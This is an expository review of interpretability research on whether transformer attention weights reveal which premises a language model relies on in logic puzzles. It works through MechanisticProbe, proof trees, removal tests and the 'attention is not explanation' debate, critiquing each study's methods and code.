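# Attention weights as evidence of which premises a language model uses in an inference

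## What attention weights are, and what it means for a model to use a premise

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. Most large language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer computes attention weights as it runs, which are numbers between zero and one that set how much each position in the text copies from each other position. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record these weights.

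Suppose a language model is given a logic puzzle, with a few premises (facts or rules from which one may infer the answer) followed by a question. A natural inference is that the model used the premises with the largest attention weights. Some researchers have gone further and assembled proofs from attention weights. Others deny that the weights explain a model's answers, and still others use attention as evidence but correct the weights first.

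### A small problem and its proof tree

Consider a prompt of four short sentences, in this order:

- P1: Rex is a dog.
- P2: All cats purr.
- P3: All dogs bark.
- Question: Does Rex bark?

The answer is yes, and it follows from P1 and P3 together. P2 is a distractor, a premise in the prompt that the correct inference does not need.

A proof tree sets out the inference as a diagram. Its leaves are premises, and its inner nodes are conclusions that follow from the nodes below them, up to the final conclusion at the root:

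```
              Rex barks
             /         \
  P1: Rex is a dog    P3: All dogs bark
```

Sun and Saparov (2025) use the same notion in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* Their simplest trees consist of a fact that an individual belongs to a kind, a rule about that kind, and the property that follows. They also give a two-step case, in which one derives B and then C from A, "if A then B" and "if B then C". Longer proofs like this are harder to find inside a model because no sentence in the prompt asserts B.

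### Why the answer is not enough

A model that answers "yes" about Rex may have drawn the inference in the tree, or it may have learned from its training text that dogs bark and not needed P3. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how far such knowledge goes by giving GPT-4 the questions from several logic benchmarks without their premises. GPT-4 still got 52.1% right on LogiQA 2.0, a set of multiple-choice questions from the Chinese civil service exam, compared with 25% for guessing.

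The effect also appears when the premises are false. In *Steamroller Problems* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0.994 on puzzles whose rules were true, 0.902 on puzzles about invented kinds of things, and 0.686 on puzzles whose rules were false. GPT-3 is an old model, and GPT-4 scored 0.974 on the false rules in the same experiment, though distractors lowered its score to 0.833.

Models can also take shortcuts based on a puzzle's wording. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) describes puzzles of the form "Sally is a cat. True or false: Sally is a vertebrate", in which exactly one rule in the prompt mentioned vertebrates. A model could answer by finding that rule and checking it for the word "not", and InstructGPT answered almost perfectly. The remedy was to add a distractor such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate", which makes this shortcut useless. In the Rex problem, P2 does not serve as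 such a distractor because it does not mention barking. A model that only matched "bark" in the question to "bark" in P3 would answer correctly without P1.

Chen and colleagues found a shortcut in their own benchmark, which asks whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a paragraph of premises. A rule that only checks whether the statement occurs in the paragraph and how it is worded scores 71.8%, higher than six of the ten models they tested. They then re-scored the models on the items that the rule gets wrong. GPT-5.5 (April 2026 version) fell only from 88.8% to 83.2%, while the older Llama3-70B fell from 64.6% to 49.1%. So GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, relied little on the shortcut. But these scores are averages over many items, and they don't show how the model reached any one answer.

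Asking a model to write out its steps is of limited help in finding out which premises it used. *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (2024) tested Llama 2 and other models of that generation and found that they often reached correct answers through flawed written reasoning. Such flaws are one reason to look for a proof tree in the model's internals. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) used attention weights to investigate whether models recall an answer from the training text or work through the steps.

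### One attention head, step by step

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and every layer adds its output to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A typical layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Only the heads move information from one position to another.

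Take one head at position $i$. From the vector at $i$ it computes a query, and from the vector at each position $j$ that it may read it computes a key. Queries and keys are shorter vectors, which the head obtains by multiplying the residual stream by matrices that the model learned in training. The dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each, gives a score $s_{ij}$. A function with the name softmax then turns the scores into weights:

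$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raw attention means these weights without further processing.

Language models that write text from left to right apply a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Attention Is All You Need* does this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the mask, a position could attend during training to the token the model is supposed to predict there.

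Next, the head copies. It computes a value vector from each position that it reads, multiplies it by the attention weight, and sums the results. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the whole operation in one line:

$$y_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as the head receives it. The matrix $W^V$ and the constant $b^V$ (which many newer models omit) produce the value vector, and the output projection $W^O$ maps it back to the size of the residual stream. So $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the output projection, which is what the head can contribute from position $j$. With a causal mask, the sum runs only over $j \le i$. The model adds the outputs $y_i$ of all the heads in the layer to the residual stream at position $i$. The feed-forward network also adds its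 output, and the next layer takes the result as input.

The weight $a_{ij}$ comes from the queries and keys, while $f(x_j)$ comes from a different pair of matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's choice of positions to read is therefore separable from what it copies out of them. An attention weight measures the share of attention a position gets, but not the size or content of $f(x_j)$, the vector it multiplies.

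Attention to P3 consists of many weights, not a single number. Hou and colleagues point out that a prompt of 100 tokens gives millions of weights in LLaMA, the model they studied, because every head in every layer has its own set. P3 also covers several tokens. Anyone who reports how much a model attended to a premise has therefore chosen which layers, heads and tokens to count and how to combine them.

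At the last token of the prompt, the answer position, the model converts the final residual stream vector into probabilities for the next token, such as "Yes" or "No". P1 and P3 can affect the answer only through that vector.

Information from a premise can reach the answer position by more than one route, and the order of the sentences determines which routes exist. Because of the mask, the tokens of P1 cannot attend to P2 or P3, while the tokens of P3 can attend to P1 and the tokens of the question can attend to all three premises. In an early layer, the position of "Rex" in the question might copy from P1 the information that Rex is a dog, and in a later layer the answer position might copy it from "Rex" in the question. P1 would then have contributed to the answer even though the answer position never gave it any weight. Researchers use the term "mixing" for the general process by which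 the vector at one position comes to hold information from other positions.

### Attended, reached, depended

People who read attention as a record of reasoning often run together claims that the formula keeps apart. For P3 they are:

- The model attended to P3. Some head, at some position, gave a large weight to P3's tokens.
- P3's content reached the answer position. The residual stream there holds information that came from P3.
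- The answer depended on P3. Without P3, or with a different sentence in its place, the model would have given another answer, or the same answer with another probability.

Heavy attention to a premise does not guarantee that its content reaches the answer. If $f(x_j)$ is close to zero, even a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing to the residual stream, and Kobayashi and colleagues use this case to argue against relying on the weights alone. Some positions, known as attention sinks, receive heavy weight regardless of the text there. A head may also copy P3's content to a position from which no later component moves it to the answer.

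Content from a premise can also reach the answer position without affecting the answer. Researchers usually check whether it has arrived with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the model's internal values. Suppose a probe at the answer position can distinguish prompts that contain "All dogs bark" from prompts that do not. This shows that the information is present, but not that any later step uses it. A model trained on plenty of text about barking dogs may produce "yes" regardless of the premise.

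An answer can depend on a premise even if the answer position doesn't attend to it, as the route through "Rex" in the question shows. It can also depend on a premise when no head copies any of the premise's content, because softmax makes the weights sum to 1. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, deleting the middle one raises the other two weights from 0.67 and 0.09 to 0.88 and 0.12. A distractor with a negligible value vector can therefore still affect the answer by taking weight away from a premise that matters.

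### Premise use

The question behind all this is what the answer rests on, so the definition of use should follow dependence. A model uses a premise if removing or changing that premise would change the model's answer or its probability. The corresponding experiment is a removal test: delete the premise, alter it, or block the model's access to it, and measure the change in the output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the version for a single token, and for a premise $P_k$ in the Rex problem it becomes:

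$$\Delta_k = p(\text{yes} \mid \text{full prompt}) - p(\text{yes} \mid \text{prompt without } P_k)$$

If $\Delta_k$ is zero, deleting the premise does not change the probability of "yes". In practice almost any deletion changes it a little, so use is a matter of degree, and classifying a premise as used or unused requires a threshold.

Use in this sense is a fact about a model and a prompt, and it can differ from what logic requires. A model may use P2, which is irrelevant, and fail to use P3, which is not. That makes the definition informative, because different ways of arriving at "yes" predict different results when someone deletes a premise:

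| How the model arrives at "yes" | Delete P1 | Delete P2 | Delete P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from P1 and P3 | changes | no change | changes |
| P1, plus training knowledge that dogs bark | changes | no change | no change |
| Matching "bark" in the question to "bark" in P3 | no change | no change | changes |
| Rex sounds like a dog's name, and dogs bark | no change | no change | no change |

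Only the inference from P1 and P3 fits the proof tree. The third row also shows why using one premise is weak evidence of reasoning, because the word-matching model uses P3 without doing any reasoning.

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. A model might draw the inference from P3 when P3 is present but fall back on its training when P3 is missing, so deleting P3 would not change the answer. The model still uses P3 by the definition, because changing what P3 says would change the answer, but a test that only deletes premises would miss this. Ferrando and colleagues describe a similar problem inside models, where other components sometimes compensate when researchers disable one. Altering the premise often avoids the problem. If P3 is replaced with "No dogs bark", a model that relies on the prompt should switch to "no", while a model that relies on its training should still answer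 "yes". Invented words also help because the training text contains no information about them, which is why Sun and Saparov use them in their puzzles.

Chen and colleagues ran a coarse test of this kind on all the premises at once. They paired each question with the paragraph from another item, which made "uncertain" the correct answer to every question. GPT-4o-mini answered "uncertain" every time, but this is weak evidence that it used the paragraph, because it also gives that answer on 67.7% of the ordinary items, about twice as often as it should. Llama3-8B does not overuse "uncertain" in this way. It scored 36.95% against the original answers, close to the 35.0% that a model always answering "uncertain" would get. This is better evidence that its answers depend on the paragraph, but it does not show which sentences they depend on.

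Removing each sentence separately can find the leaves of a proof tree, but not an intermediate conclusion such as B in the two-step proof, because B is not in the prompt to be deleted. To learn whether the model derived B, and at what stage, one has to look at what happens between the layers, and attention weights are the most readily available record of that.

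## The view that attention patterns reveal the proof tree

Hou and colleagues make the strongest case for reading proof trees from attention weights. They hypothesize that a model answering a multi-step question builds something like the correct proof tree internally, and they use a method called MechanisticProbe to try to recover that tree from the model's attention weights.

The hypothesis is plausible because attention heads can work through a tree step by step. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) reverse-engineered a transformer trained on a symbolic multi-step task and found "deduction heads", which move the computation one level up a tree. These heads occur in consecutive layers, so the model can move up several levels in a single forward pass. That transformer was trained only for this task, whereas Hou and colleagues looked for trees in GPT-2 and LLaMA, which were trained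 on ordinary text.

### How MechanisticProbe works

MechanisticProbe makes two predictions about each premise in the prompt: whether the correct inference needs it and, if so, its height in the tree. With $A$ for the attention weights, $V$ for the set of needed premises and $G$ for the tree, Hou and colleagues write this as

$$P(G \mid A) = P(V \mid A)\; P(G \mid V, A)$$

Their trees put a rule above the fact it applies to, whereas the tree for Rex puts both under a conclusion. In their format, P1 ("Rex is a dog") would have height 0 and P3 ("All dogs bark") height 1. Their trees never have more than one node at any height above 0, so the heights are enough to reconstruct the tree.

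The full set of weights is far too large for a simple classifier, so they reduce it. In the GPT-2 experiment, every premise is a single token. They take the weights that the last token of the prompt gives to each premise and average them over the heads in each layer. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so each premise has 12 numbers. They chose not to trace attention back through the layers because, as they prove in an appendix, the first token would dominate the result in a deep model.

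LLaMA's attention weights need more reduction because its premises are whole sentences. The researchers used the attention from all the question's tokens, not only the last, and combined the weights on each premise's tokens into one number per layer. They also left out layers whose attention LLaMA can do without. They found these by switching off attention in one layer after another, starting from the top, as long as the total loss of accuracy stayed below 5%. On logic puzzles, this removed 13 of LLaMA's 32 layers when the prompt contained four solved examples (4-shot), and 18 after fine-tuning (further training on the task).

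The paper is inconsistent about how it combines the token weights. The text takes the largest weight over the question's tokens and then the mean over the premise's tokens, but the formula beside it takes the largest weight in both steps. Suppose that after the first step the three tokens of the needed premise, "All dogs bark", have weights of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25, and those of a distractor, "All cats purr", have 0.30, 0.03 and 0.02. The means are 0.25 and 0.12, which separates the two sentences, but the maxima are both 0.30 because both sentences contain "All". In a footnote, Hou and colleagues explain that they use the mean because the maximum does not distinguish sentences that share many words. Their released code, *MechanisticProbe* (2023), follows the text for 4-shot LLaMA, so the formula is probably a misprint.

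The predictions come from a nearest-neighbor classifier. It classifies a premise by finding the eight labeled premises with the most similar numbers and taking a majority vote of their labels, with closer premises counting for more. Hou and colleagues chose such a simple classifier so that a good result would reflect information in the attention weights and not additional computation by the classifier.

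The classifier doesn't assume that needed premises receive more attention. It could succeed even if they received unusually little in layer 3 and a middling amount in layer 9. A high score therefore shows that the weights contain information about the tree, but not that one could find the tree by picking the premises with the largest weights. The labels also come from the correct tree, so if a model reached its answer from the wrong premises, MechanisticProbe has no labeled examples for recognizing the tree the model used.

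They measure success with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and average it over the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. They then compare the result $F$ with the result $F_{\text{rand}}$ for a model of the same design with random, untrained parameters:

$$S = \frac{F - F_{\text{rand}}}{1 - F_{\text{rand}}}$$

A score of 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than the untrained model's, and 1 means perfect classification. The paper multiplies both F1 and $S$ by 100. For puzzles with four premises, for example, selection from LLaMA's attention has an F1 of 79.24, against 62.38 for the untrained model, so the score is 100 × (79.24 − 62.38) / (100 − 62.38), or about 45. Below, "selection score" means $S$ for finding the needed premises, and "height score" means $S$ for placing them in the tree.

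The *MechanisticProbe* code processes 4-shot LLaMA and the untrained model differently. For 4-shot LLaMA, it takes the largest weight over the question's tokens, puts four solved examples in the prompt and leaves out 13 layers. For the untrained model, it averages over the question's tokens, adds no examples and keeps every layer. Some of the difference between the two results could come from the processing instead of the training.

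### GPT-2 and the k-th smallest number

The clearest results come from an artificial task in which GPT-2 is given a list of 16 numbers and has to find the k-th smallest. The proof tree has the k smallest numbers as its leaves and the k-th smallest as its root. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each k from 1 to 8, and every copy answered more than 91% of the test lists correctly.

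The selection scores of these copies ranged from 76.61 to 93.71, and their height scores from 88.17 to 98.05. GPT-2 without fine-tuning got 0% of the answers right, and its selection scores ranged from 5.88 to 25.87. So the tree became visible in the attention weights of models that had learned the task.

The layer-by-layer results also fit the hypothesis that GPT-2 first finds the k smallest numbers and then finds the k-th among them. With weights from only the early layers, the classifier already selected the right numbers well, but it couldn't reliably identify the root until layer 10 of 12. Results from a harder version of the task, with 64 numbers and k up to 32, also fit. As k grew, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 15%. The selection score stayed above 30, but the height score dropped to 0 at around k = 20, so GPT-2 could still roughly pick out the small numbers when it could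 no longer find the right one among them.

This is good evidence that attention can follow the structure of a task, but this task is about as favorable to the method as possible. Each premise is one token, a premise's relevance depends only on its size, and each model was fine-tuned only on this task.

### LLaMA on logic puzzles

The most direct results on proof trees come from ProofWriter, a dataset of short English facts and rules with a statement to judge true or false. Hou and colleagues tested LLaMA 7B, a model from early 2023, on puzzles whose proof trees have depth 0 (the prompt already contains the answer) or depth 1 (the answer requires applying one rule).

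They left out deeper trees because a deeper puzzle can have more than one correct tree. In their example, the premises are "Erin is cold", "If someone is cold then they are rough" and "If someone is rough then they are white", and the question is whether Erin is white. A model could first infer that Erin is rough, or it could first combine the two rules into "If someone is cold then they are white" and then apply the result to Erin. Nobody knows in advance which order LLaMA follows, so there is no single tree to test against.

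The restriction is reasonable and still leaves 70% of the dataset, but it removes the puzzles for which a proof tree would be most informative. A one-step proof has no intermediate conclusion, such as "Erin is rough", for the method to find.

These are the results for trees of depth 1. The fine-tuned model answered every question correctly at every length.

| Premises in the prompt | 4-shot accuracy (%) | 4-shot selection | 4-shot height | Fine-tuned selection | Fine-tuned height |
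|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.12 | 44.83 | 93.34 | 48.14 | 96.22 |
| 8 | 92.19 | 27.39 | 83.75 | 40.09 | 96.44 |
| 12 | 90.53 | 26.23 | 77.58 | 32.70 | 93.45 |
| 16 | 89.55 | 17.18 | 77.85 | 21.07 | 89.31 |
| 20 | 88.38 | 11.10 | 79.99 | 15.84 | 94.11 |
| 24 | 86.13 | 9.39 | 80.32 | 17.33 | 94.42 |

The height scores stay high, but the selection scores fall sharply as the number of distractors grows. In the 4-shot setting, the selection score falls from 44.83 to 9.39, while accuracy falls only from 95.12% to 86.13%. The score of 9.39 is for 24 premises, where the F1 is 53.25, compared with 48.40 for the untrained model. If two of the 24 premises are needed, a classifier that labeled every premise a distractor would have an F1 of about 48. So LLaMA's attention, processed in this way, provides very little information about which premises matter in a long prompt.

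With more than 20 distractors in the prompt, the fine-tuned model is always right, yet its selection score falls to 17.33. Unless the dataset contains a shortcut, the model is presumably finding the premises it needs. The low score is therefore more likely to come from averaging over the heads than from a failure by LLaMA. If only one or two heads in a layer attend to the relevant premises, the average mixes their weights with those of all the others. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that heads can have different functions and that their averaging ignores this. An alternative is to learn how heavily to weight each head. When the score is a plain average over heads, a low value is poor evidence that a model failed to use a premise.

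The opposite mismatch appears in their third task, a set of school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The weights separate needed from unneeded statements almost perfectly, with selection scores of 97.49 for trees of depth 1 and 96.49 for depth 2, but 4-shot LLaMA answers only about 56% and 55% of these questions correctly.

It is also unclear what the selection score measures. On ProofWriter it plateaus at layer 2, while the height score keeps rising until the middle layers. Hou and colleagues conclude that LLaMA finds the needed premises first and works out the reasoning step afterwards, but a model might find those premises by matching words. In the Rex problem, P1 shares "Rex" with the question and P3 shares "bark", while the distractor P2 shares neither. Heads that attend to repeated words would give P1 and P3 a distinctive pattern of weights without any inference.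 This would also fit the fall in the selection scores, since a longer prompt is more likely to contain distractors that mention the same names and properties.

### Does height mean anything more than "fact" or "rule"?

The height scores are the best part of the ProofWriter evidence because they remain high even in long prompts. But in a tree of depth 1, a classifier could get every height right by telling facts from rules, without any information about the order in which LLaMA used them. The premise at height 0 is a fact, such as "Erin is cold", which is short and names an individual. The premise at height 1 is a rule, such as "If someone is cold then they are rough", which is longer and begins with "If".

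The facts might also be identifiable from their position in the prompt, because the *MechanisticProbe* code always puts them before the rules when it builds the prompts from which it collects attention weights.

Comparing LLaMA with an untrained model may not remove this problem. LLaMA, unlike the untrained model, has surely learned to treat "If" differently from "Erin", and its attention could reflect that difference whether or not it is reasoning. The appendix gives some reason for concern, because the height classifier scores a perfect 100 on the untrained model too when the prompt has only two premises. The untrained model can't be reasoning, so some surface feature must be enough to tell the two premises apart. With four or more premises, the classifier's F1 on the untrained model is much lower, between about 44 and 55.

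The height scores may reflect sentence type, but Hou and colleagues report no test that would settle the question. One test would be to apply the height classifier to the distractors. If it gave height 1 to rules that play no part in the inference, it would be detecting rules. Another would be to use deeper puzzles with two rules at different heights, provided that only one order of inference made sense.

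The ARC results support the view a little. Those problems don't follow ProofWriter's fixed format of facts and rules, and the height scores are still 61.73 at depth 1 and 53.40 at depth 2. But these scores are lower than the ProofWriter scores, and the code again sorts the statements into two groups and puts one group first.

### Does the model use the tree?

Any probe, even one with a perfect score, may detect information that plays no part in the model's answer. Hou and colleagues raise this objection and offer three pieces of evidence against it.

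One is a pruning experiment on the fine-tuned GPT-2 models. For each head, they averaged the attention from the last token over the test lists and computed its entropy in two ways. Entropy is low when most of the weight falls on a few items. Low "size entropy" means that the head concentrates on numbers of a particular rank, such as the smallest or second smallest, wherever they appear in the list, while low "position entropy" means that it concentrates on particular places in the list, whatever numbers are there. They then removed heads in order, starting with the lowest entropy.

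Removing 10% of the heads, ranked by size entropy, caused a large drop in accuracy, while removing 40% ranked by position entropy had little effect, and for k = 1 accuracy remained high even with 90% removed. The tree depends on the size of the numbers and not on their position, so GPT-2's accuracy depends on the same heads from which MechanisticProbe gets its information.

This result answers the objection that the attention patterns play no part in producing the model's answer, at least for this task. It doesn't establish that GPT-2 follows the tree, because any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to compare sizes. A model that counted how many numbers were smaller than each one would also fail without its size-sensitive heads. Removing a head also removes everything it does, at every position in the text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the attention from the last token to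 the k smallest numbers.

More important for logic problems, they did not repeat the experiment on ProofWriter or ARC, so the GPT-2 result does not show that LLaMA's answers depend on the heads or premises that the probe picks out.

For ProofWriter they report correlations instead. They drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 puzzles and computed 4-shot LLaMA's accuracy and both scores for each sample. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the selection score. The height correlation is substantial and is the main reason to think that the height score is related to reasoning.

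But the correlation is between samples, so it doesn't show that LLaMA answers a particular puzzle correctly because its attention follows the tree. Another factor, such as prompt length, could affect both numbers. The table above shows higher accuracy and higher height scores for 4 premises than for 24, and the code draws its samples from puzzles of mixed lengths. The weak result for selection also fits poorly with the hypothesis. If the model had to find the right premises before reasoning from them, one would expect better selection to go with better answers.

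The third piece of evidence comes closer to a removal test. The researchers negated one distractor in each puzzle, changing "Erin is cold" to "That Erin is cold is false", for example, which should not change the answer. LLaMA's accuracy fell by around 10% in samples with a height score below 70 and rose by around 4% in samples with high scores. So LLaMA's answers depended more on irrelevant premises where the tree was harder to find in the attention weights.

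That is what the view predicts, and it concerns premise use directly. The execution is flawed, however. The paper says the distractor is chosen at random, but the *MechanisticProbe* code starts with the puzzle's first sentence and moves on only if that sentence occurs in the stored proof. The experiment also altered only distractors. A stronger test would have altered the premises that the probe had marked as needed and checked whether the answers changed.

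### Reading success from an attention map

A more recent study, *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (Hsiao and Dutta, 2025), uses attention in a simpler way. Hsiao and Dutta compared 23 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, then investigated why only some of them could write out a correct proof. For the attention analysis, they gave the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, and the smallest version of GPT-2 the same puzzle after three solved examples. The task was to prove that Wren is transparent from the premises "Sterpuses are transparent" and "Wren is a sterpus". Gemma wrote a correct proof. GPT-2 repeated both premises and then ended with "Wren is a sterpus" instead of the conclusion.

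Hsiao and Dutta scored every token in the text up to the final "Wren is", using the first head of the last layer. In GPT-2, words such as "Every" and "is" scored high. In Gemma, the high-scoring words were "loud", "liquid" and "transparent", the last of which completes the proof. Hsiao and Dutta conclude that models capable of correct reasoning attend more to the next correct token and to words of the right grammatical type.

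We can't generalize much from a single puzzle and two very different models. The first head of GPT-2's last layer has no particular relation to the first head of Gemma's, so comparing other heads could give a different result. An analysis of all the heads in the last layer partly addresses this. In 13 of Gemma's 16 heads, "transparent" received more attention from the last position than any other token except the first. But the caption for that analysis shows Gemma's text already ending in "transparent". If the caption is right, the heads may just have been matching two copies of the same word.

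Attention to "transparent" also does not identify a premise, because before the model completes the proof, the word has already appeared in the premise about sterpuses, in the statement to prove, and in the model's own repetition of the premise. A model that copied the end of the statement to prove would also attend to "transparent", and it would give the right answer without using either premise.

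The scoring method has a problem of its own. Let $A_{ji}$ be the weight that position $j$ gives to position $i$. The first part of the score is the total attention that position $i$ receives:

$$G_i = \sum_{j} A_{ji}$$

In an attention map with one row for each reading position, this is the sum of a column. Under a causal mask, column sums favor early tokens. Take the Rex prompt, treat each sentence as a single position for simplicity, and suppose that the model attends evenly to everything it can see:

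| Reading position | P1 | P2 | P3 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| P3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Question | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Column sum** | **2.08** | **1.08** | **0.58** | **0.25** |

Each position spreads its attention evenly, yet P1's total is more than three times P3's. This is because more positions can attend to an early sentence, and because the first few positions divide their attention among few positions, so each gets a large share. The column sum for position $i$ in a text of $n$ tokens is $1/i + 1/(i+1) + \dots + 1/n$. With 100 tokens, that gives 4.19 for the second token, 0.71 for the fiftieth and 0.01 for the last. Dividing each column sum by the number of positions that can attend to it would correct for the first cause but not the second. In the table, the values would still fall from 0.52 for P1 to 0.25 for the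 question.

Hsiao and Dutta set the first token's total to zero, a common precaution because the first token is often an attention sink. This doesn't remove the slope across the other tokens. In the example, P1 drops out and the distractor P2 ranks first.

Their full score adds a second term, which pulls in the other direction. They multiply each column by its total and then rescale it to sum to one, but as they print the formulas, the multiplication cancels out. What remains for position $i$ is

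$$P_i = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{G_j}$$

This is the attention that position $i$ gives to itself and other positions, with more weight on positions that receive little attention in total. Late tokens score well on it because only they can attend to other late tokens. With the first position set to zero, the sum of both terms in the Rex example is 1.54 for P2, 1.46 for P3 and 1.91 for the question. The bias no longer simply favours early tokens, but the score still ranks sentences that the model has treated alike, and it still puts the distractor above the premise that the inference needs.

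Position could therefore affect which words are highlighted in the Gemma and GPT-2 maps. "Every", "loud" and "liquid" do not occur in the Wren puzzle, so they must come from the solved examples earlier in the prompt. A fairer test would compare each token's score with the score it would get if attention were spread evenly, or move the same premise to different places in the prompt.

Column patterns also appear in newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* examines R1-Distill-Llama-8B as it decides whether a defendant is guilty. It finds that the later layers contain "receiver heads", whose attention maps have clear vertical stripes, meaning that many later positions attend to the same earlier text. In a form of removal test, masking facts from the indictment mainly affected the sentences in which the model restated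 those facts. This is more direct evidence of dependence than the stripes are, but it concerns the written reasoning, and a model can restate a fact that has no influence on its verdict.

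## The view that attention weights do not explain a prediction

When Hou and colleagues published MechanisticProbe in 2023, researchers had been debating for four years whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The debate began with text classifiers and simple question-answering models, so only some of its arguments apply to identifying which premises a language model uses.

### Attention and other measures of importance

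If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tests this with two such measures. The first is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a word's input changes very slightly. The second is leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time and measures how much the output changes.

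Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and gives each word a vector that also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model predicts from that average. The tasks included classifying film reviews, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions from bAbI, a set of short artificial stories in which each question requires one, two or three supporting sentences. bAbI is the closest of these to reasoning from premises.

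They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.

| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
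| bAbI, one supporting sentence | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Agreement is much higher there, so Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the problem. Each vector it produces may depend on every word in the text, but a reader takes the attention weight on that vector to be about one word.

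The low values of τ are weaker evidence against attention than they look, because τ counts every pair of words equally, even pairs in which neither word matters. In a 20-word text with two important words, two measures could agree perfectly on which two are important, order the rest at random, and still have an average τ of only about 0.19. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this noise, but reply that it should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which is generally much higher. But gradients and leave-one-out both measure what happens when a word changes, so they might also agree about the order of the unimportant words. As Jain and Wallace themselves say, the correlations don't show whether attention picks out the few words that matter most.

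### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also asked whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction. They kept the trained model and its word vectors fixed and replaced only the attention weights. First they shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering.

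"Attention is not Explanation" reports that, for many texts, very different attention weights gave almost the same output. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 in both cases, which is a confident "negative". Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of 0.006. An exception was the task of recognizing diabetes from hospital records, where changing the weights did change the output when the model predicted diabetes, probably because a few words were decisive.

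*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reproduces an example that resembles a small premise-selection problem. The story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden", and the question is where Sandra is. The model attended most to "garden" in the second sentence. Moving the attention to "garden" in the first sentence left the output almost the same, though anyone reading the altered weights would conclude that the model had used the irrelevant sentence about John.

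However, both sentences contain the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, point out that the alternative weights in the question-answering examples fall on another occurrence of the correct word, so it is unsurprising that the answer stayed the same. If John had gone to the kitchen, the same shift might well have changed the answer. They also note that shuffling the weights had much more effect on questions about CNN news articles, where the model has to pick one name from the text.

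Since everything except the weights was fixed, an unchanged output means the vectors were largely interchangeable for that decision. Either the text was redundant or the BiLSTM had spread the relevant information over many positions. In both cases, a large weight on a word is poor evidence that the prediction depended on that word.

### Erasing the sentences with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They tested only whether the weights rank the vectors that the attention layer receives by their importance to the decision, regardless of how the model had processed the original words before that layer. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. The classifiers identified the topic of questions on Yahoo Answers and predicted the ratings in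 IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

One of their models gives a weight to each sentence, typically ten or fewer per text, so its weights have the same form as weights on premises. They compared erasing the sentence with the highest weight to erasing a random one. Erasing the highest-weighted sentence nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and in most of the exceptions the two sentences had nearly equal weights. But in 84.2% to 89.6% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the model's decision.

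Redundancy explains part of this, as Serrano and Smith note, since several sentences in a question about sports may each reveal the topic. Logic puzzles usually have less redundancy. If P3 is missing from the Rex prompt, for example, no other sentence implies that dogs bark. So these results don't show that erasing the premise with the most attention would usually leave a model's answer unchanged.

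They then erased items in order of attention until the decision changed, and compared this with erasing them in order of gradient, here the rate at which the decision score changes with each attention weight. They tested 16 models with an encoder, which mixes information between words or sentences before the final attention layer. In 10 of these, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

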